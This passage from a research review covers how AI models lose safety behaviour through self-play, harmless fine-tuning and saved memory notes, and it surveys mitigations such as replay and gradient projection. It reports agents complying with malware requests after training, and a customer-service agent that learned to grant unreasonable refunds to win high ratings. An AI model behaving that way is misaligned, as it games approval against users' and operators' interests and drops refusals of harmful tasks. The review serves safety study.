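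Another safeguard would be to give the old and new versions the same sample of ordinary prompts and look for large differences in their answers. This is close to measuring prior-task KL, and it doesn't require a list of behaviours in advance. A person would still have to decide whether any change was good. Neither company has reported using such a comparison to decide on a release.

A later and mostly harmless case shows how a habit that nobody tested for can spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI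 retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

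## Safety behaviour after self-play and accumulated experience

Training can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when that change isn't rewarded. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models that had taught themselves to code better. After practising on harmless problems, all four complied with more harmful requests than before. Agents whose weights are frozen also become readier to carry out harmful tasks after saving notes on harmless ones. Methods that treat safety as an earlier task to be retained can prevent most of the loss in supervised fine-tuning, but this may not apply to the four models, which were trained with reinforcement learning.

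### A model that sets its own problems

The four models came from Absolute Zero, a self-play method that uses no outside data. One model alternates between two roles:

1. As the proposer, it writes a coding problem. The problem may ask for a program's output, for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits some examples.
2. A Python interpreter checks that the problem works, and the proposer earns a reward based on how much the model can learn from it.
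3. As the solver, the same model attempts the problem. Python checks the answer, and the solver earns a reward if it is correct.

This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model's scores from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test and from 19.9% to 31.7% on a programming test. But neither reward depends on how the model answers harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues compared each Absolute Zero model with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. This table gives scores before and after self-play, in per cent. The first three tests measure the share of answers that count as safe, and RedCode-Gen measures the share of malware requests the model refuses.

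| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so the smaller Base model's drop of 4.5 points is 18 answers and could be partly chance. SALAD-Bench has over 21,000 requests, and every model lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on it.

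An answer can be safe without being a refusal. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench use trained classifiers to judge answers. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for complete compliance, counts as unsafe. An answer with explicitly prohibited content can score 4 and count as safe if it does not fully meet the user's request. A model can therefore look less safe on HEx-PHI because it has become better at answering.

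RedCode-Gen avoids that problem by counting only clear refusals. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-play and one afterwards. Useless code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the other 159 responses after self-play were not necessarily working malware.

The researchers also ran the self-play themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually.

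They found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks that the system generates. After this training, the agent carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused. On 140 risky tasks, its rate of unsafe completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%, so part of the increase in unsafe completions may reflect greater competence.

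### Harmless data

To look for the cause, Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that the smaller Coder model had generated during self-play. They found only coding tasks and nothing explicitly unsafe, so unsafe examples are an unlikely cause. They then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the starting model on all the correctly solved problems.

The SFT copy had a safe rate of 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by reinforcement. The paper does not name the test, but 63.5% is the second model's HarmBench score after self-play. If the test was HarmBench, the starting rate would be 70.5%, and the safe rate would have fallen by 7.0 points with reinforcement and 18.25 points with SFT.

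Shao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure may be a primary cause. The test shows at least that safety can be lost without a reward, because SFT does not use one. SFT's larger loss fits earlier evidence that it usually moves a model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning does. But Shao and colleagues do not report the SFT run's learning rate or coding score, and gentler settings might have preserved more safety, as they preserved skills in Joshi and colleagues' tests.

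### Why harmless training could weaken refusals

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, and it may be so shallow that a small change in the weights can undo it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, where they fine-tuned a safety-trained Qwen model on different subsets of 15,000 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, which call for the largest changes to the weights, the model complied with 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% before fine-tuning and 5.8% after fine-tuning on examples with moderate gradients. Its outputs were also closer to those of the original pretrained model (a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the moderate examples) and further from those of the safety-trained model (0.25, compared with 0.17).

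This explanation fits Absolute Zero less well. Two of its four starting models were Base models, which Qwen releases without the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They probably had little dedicated safety training to lose, yet their safe rates fell by an average of 6.7 points across the three tests.

Another possibility is that refusals weakened because the reward did not measure them. If an update improves the model's coding and also makes it refuse less, the reward reflects only the coding improvement. The SFT comparison cannot test this explanation, because its examples did not include refusals either. A direct test would add harmful requests to self-play, reward the model for refusing them, and check whether refusals still weaken.

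The loss could also be part of a general drift in the model's behaviour. If so, unrelated abilities should get worse too, and models that have drifted further should be less safe. The SFT result agrees with the second prediction, but Shao and colleagues measured neither KL divergence nor unrelated abilities in these models.

Results from Bach and colleagues suggest that the amount of change is not the whole explanation. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on four harmless tasks in a row and found that it complied with 36.7% of harmful requests, averaged over tests after each task. Capping the size of each update lowered this only to 31.2%, and using a KL penalty to keep the model near its safety-trained version lowered it only to 33.5%. If they measured that penalty only on the new tasks' prompts, it would have put little direct constraint on refusals. Luo and colleagues describe the same weakness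 for ordinary skills.

More than one explanation could be right. Safety training could be easy to undo, and a reward that doesn't measure safety would do nothing to restore it.

### Agents that save notes instead of changing their weights

An agent that learns only by saving notes can also become less safe, even though its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, which worked through software tasks for three rounds and summarised its strategies. With those notes in its prompt, the model solved 60% of 50 software tasks, up from 46%. But it refused only 54.4% of malware requests, compared with 99.4% without the notes. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

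Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026). They filled each agent's memory with experience from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The agent retrieved the three most relevant entries at each step. With a fixed memory, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and safety test. The increases were 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, which tests browser agents, and 3 to 12 points on SafeAgentBench, which tests household agents.

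A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves. To check for this, they replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates with no memory, with a memory that grew during use, and with the extra instructions:

| Model | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 / 51.0 / 38.0 | 21.2 / 27.9 / 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 / 22.0 / 17.0 | 30.1 / 36.8 / 26.8 |
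| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 / 64.0 / 49.0 | 24.5 / 32.3 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 39.0 / 51.0 / 41.0 | 25.3 / 27.9 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.0 / 79.0 / 68.0 | 15.6 / 24.5 / 16.0 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the notes caused most of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to complete tasks, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, but not when to stop. Notes of this kind accounted for 95% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART. In the remaining cases, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could complete a harmful task it previously failed for technical reasons. These cases made up 39% of Claude's total on SafeAgentBench, so a substantial part of its apparent loss of safety there was a gain in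 competence.

Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. When the memory grew during use, most of the decline in safety came early, and no model returned to its starting level. Saving refusals as well largely prevented the increase in GPT-4o's attack success rate, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Saving successful attempts at harmful tasks made it less safe.

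An agent can also learn a bad rule from a single event. In one simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was giving refunds to earn high ratings. These ratings measured approval rather than good service, as did the user ratings in GPT-4o's reward.

In separate test cases with hand-written memories, seven leading models put past ratings ahead of the interests of the user or the company 71.8% of the time on average. They never did so without a memory. Telling them to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the rate to 51.4%.

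### What frozen agents gain from feedback

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) showed that memory can be very useful. It tested frozen models on 97 banking-support tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for similar situations. In a second version, it also received the correct actions after a failure.

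Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned only the outcome, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Memory did little damage to existing skills. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large sometimes solved without memory, it still solved 11 with outcomes alone and 10 with corrections.

But Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, did not measure safety. The system filters out malicious notes, but such a filter would probably accept notes from harmless tasks, which were enough to make agents less safe in the April study. Two other features of the system might help. Each rule describes the situation it applies to, and after a failure without a correction, the agent is allowed to record only what to avoid. Testing the agent on harmful requests would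 show whether these limits are enough.

One model can also use notes written by another. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read rules that Claude had written, so shared notes might also spread unsafe behaviour. Freezing the weights makes such behaviour easier to remove, because deleting the notes restores the original model exactly.

### Treating safety as the first task

Developers who continue to train the weights can treat safety as an earlier task and use the same protections as for any other skill. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this with SFT. They gave Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. They compared ordinary SFT with six methods, including these four:

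- Dark experience replay stores and rehearses the safe model's output scores on a few hundred harmful prompts.
- A-GEM also stores harmful prompts but uses them only to correct each update.
- Learning without forgetting needs no stored prompts. It keeps the model's internal states on the new task close to those of the safe model.
- Elastic weight consolidation here protects the weights that mattered most for safety.

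Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task:

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

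The first three methods preserved safety well but lowered performance on the new task by up to 4.4 points. Elastic weight consolidation did much worse, leaving the mathematics model unsafe and preventing the code model from learning properly.

The researchers also made one tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful. After mathematics training on this data, the attack success rate was 76.7% with ordinary SFT and 2.3% with dark experience replay. But the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary SFT. The model trained with learning without forgetting refused only 3.0% of these prompts and had an attack success rate of 2.7%, but that rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful.

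### Gradient projection

A-GEM is a form of gradient projection. At each step, it calculates the gradient g for the new task and the gradient s for the stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g · s / |s|²) × s

Suppose g is (3, −2) and s is (0, 1). Their dot product is −2, so the new-task update would increase the safety loss. The formula changes g to (3, 0), which removes the conflict and keeps the rest of the update. The method protects only the behaviour that the stored examples represent, and the protection is approximate because gradients describe small changes. The method also worked less well when the new data directly contradicted the safety training. When one tenth of the data was harmful, attack success after mathematics training was 16.6%.

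Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection the other way round, to protect general abilities during safety training. Every few steps, their method calculates gradients on small samples of data about helpfulness and truthfulness. It then removes the part of the safety update that lies along those gradients, whether or not that part would harm general abilities.

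On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary safety training lowered the instruction-following score from 64.3% to 51.9%, while training with projection lowered it only to 64.0%. The score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.8% to 95.5% with ordinary training and to 97.1% with projection.

Projection impaired new learning more clearly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It raised the model's final instruction-following score from 43.3% to 57.7%, but lowered its score for resisting harmful requests from 99.9% to 94.5% and a second safety score from 59.4% to 45.8%. Projection also lengthened training in the Qwen model's SFT stage by about 60%.

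For a system like Absolute Zero, a developer would have to reverse the roles and protect the directions that matter for refusals. Sun and colleagues did not test this. They trained with SFT and DPO on fixed answers, not with reinforcement learning on new attempts.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

The method proposed by Bach and colleagues needs no safety data. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates the size of each remaining example's gradient, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. This leaves out the large gradients that did the most damage in their earlier test, as well as very small ones from which the model learns little.

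They tested it with SFT on four harmless tasks in a row. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the average task score, both averaged over the stages of training:

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.7 / 59.1 | 31.1 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2 / 46.5 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 18.3 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.6 / 54.2 | 11.8 / 55.0 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

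Random selection also reduced attack success, but by much less, so the benefit did not come only from using fewer examples. The method hardly affected Llama's task score and improved the scores of the other two models. Its main drawback was that it needed 51% more computation. Choosing the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Filtering out large gradients might not transfer well to reinforcement learning. Many of the large gradients came from tasks that required very short answers, which did not match the model's wordier style. A model that trains on its own attempts would rarely have that mismatch. Under GRPO, a rare success on a hard problem gets a large advantage, so it tends to produce a large gradient. The filter could then remove the attempts the model can learn the most from.

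### Repairing safety after self-play

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the smaller Base model's safety after self-play by training it with DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% measured before self-play. The improvement is only 13 answers out of 400, so it is uncertain how much the training helped. They do not report whether it affected the model's coding. If self-play continued, safety would probably decline again, and the developer would have to repeat the safety training.
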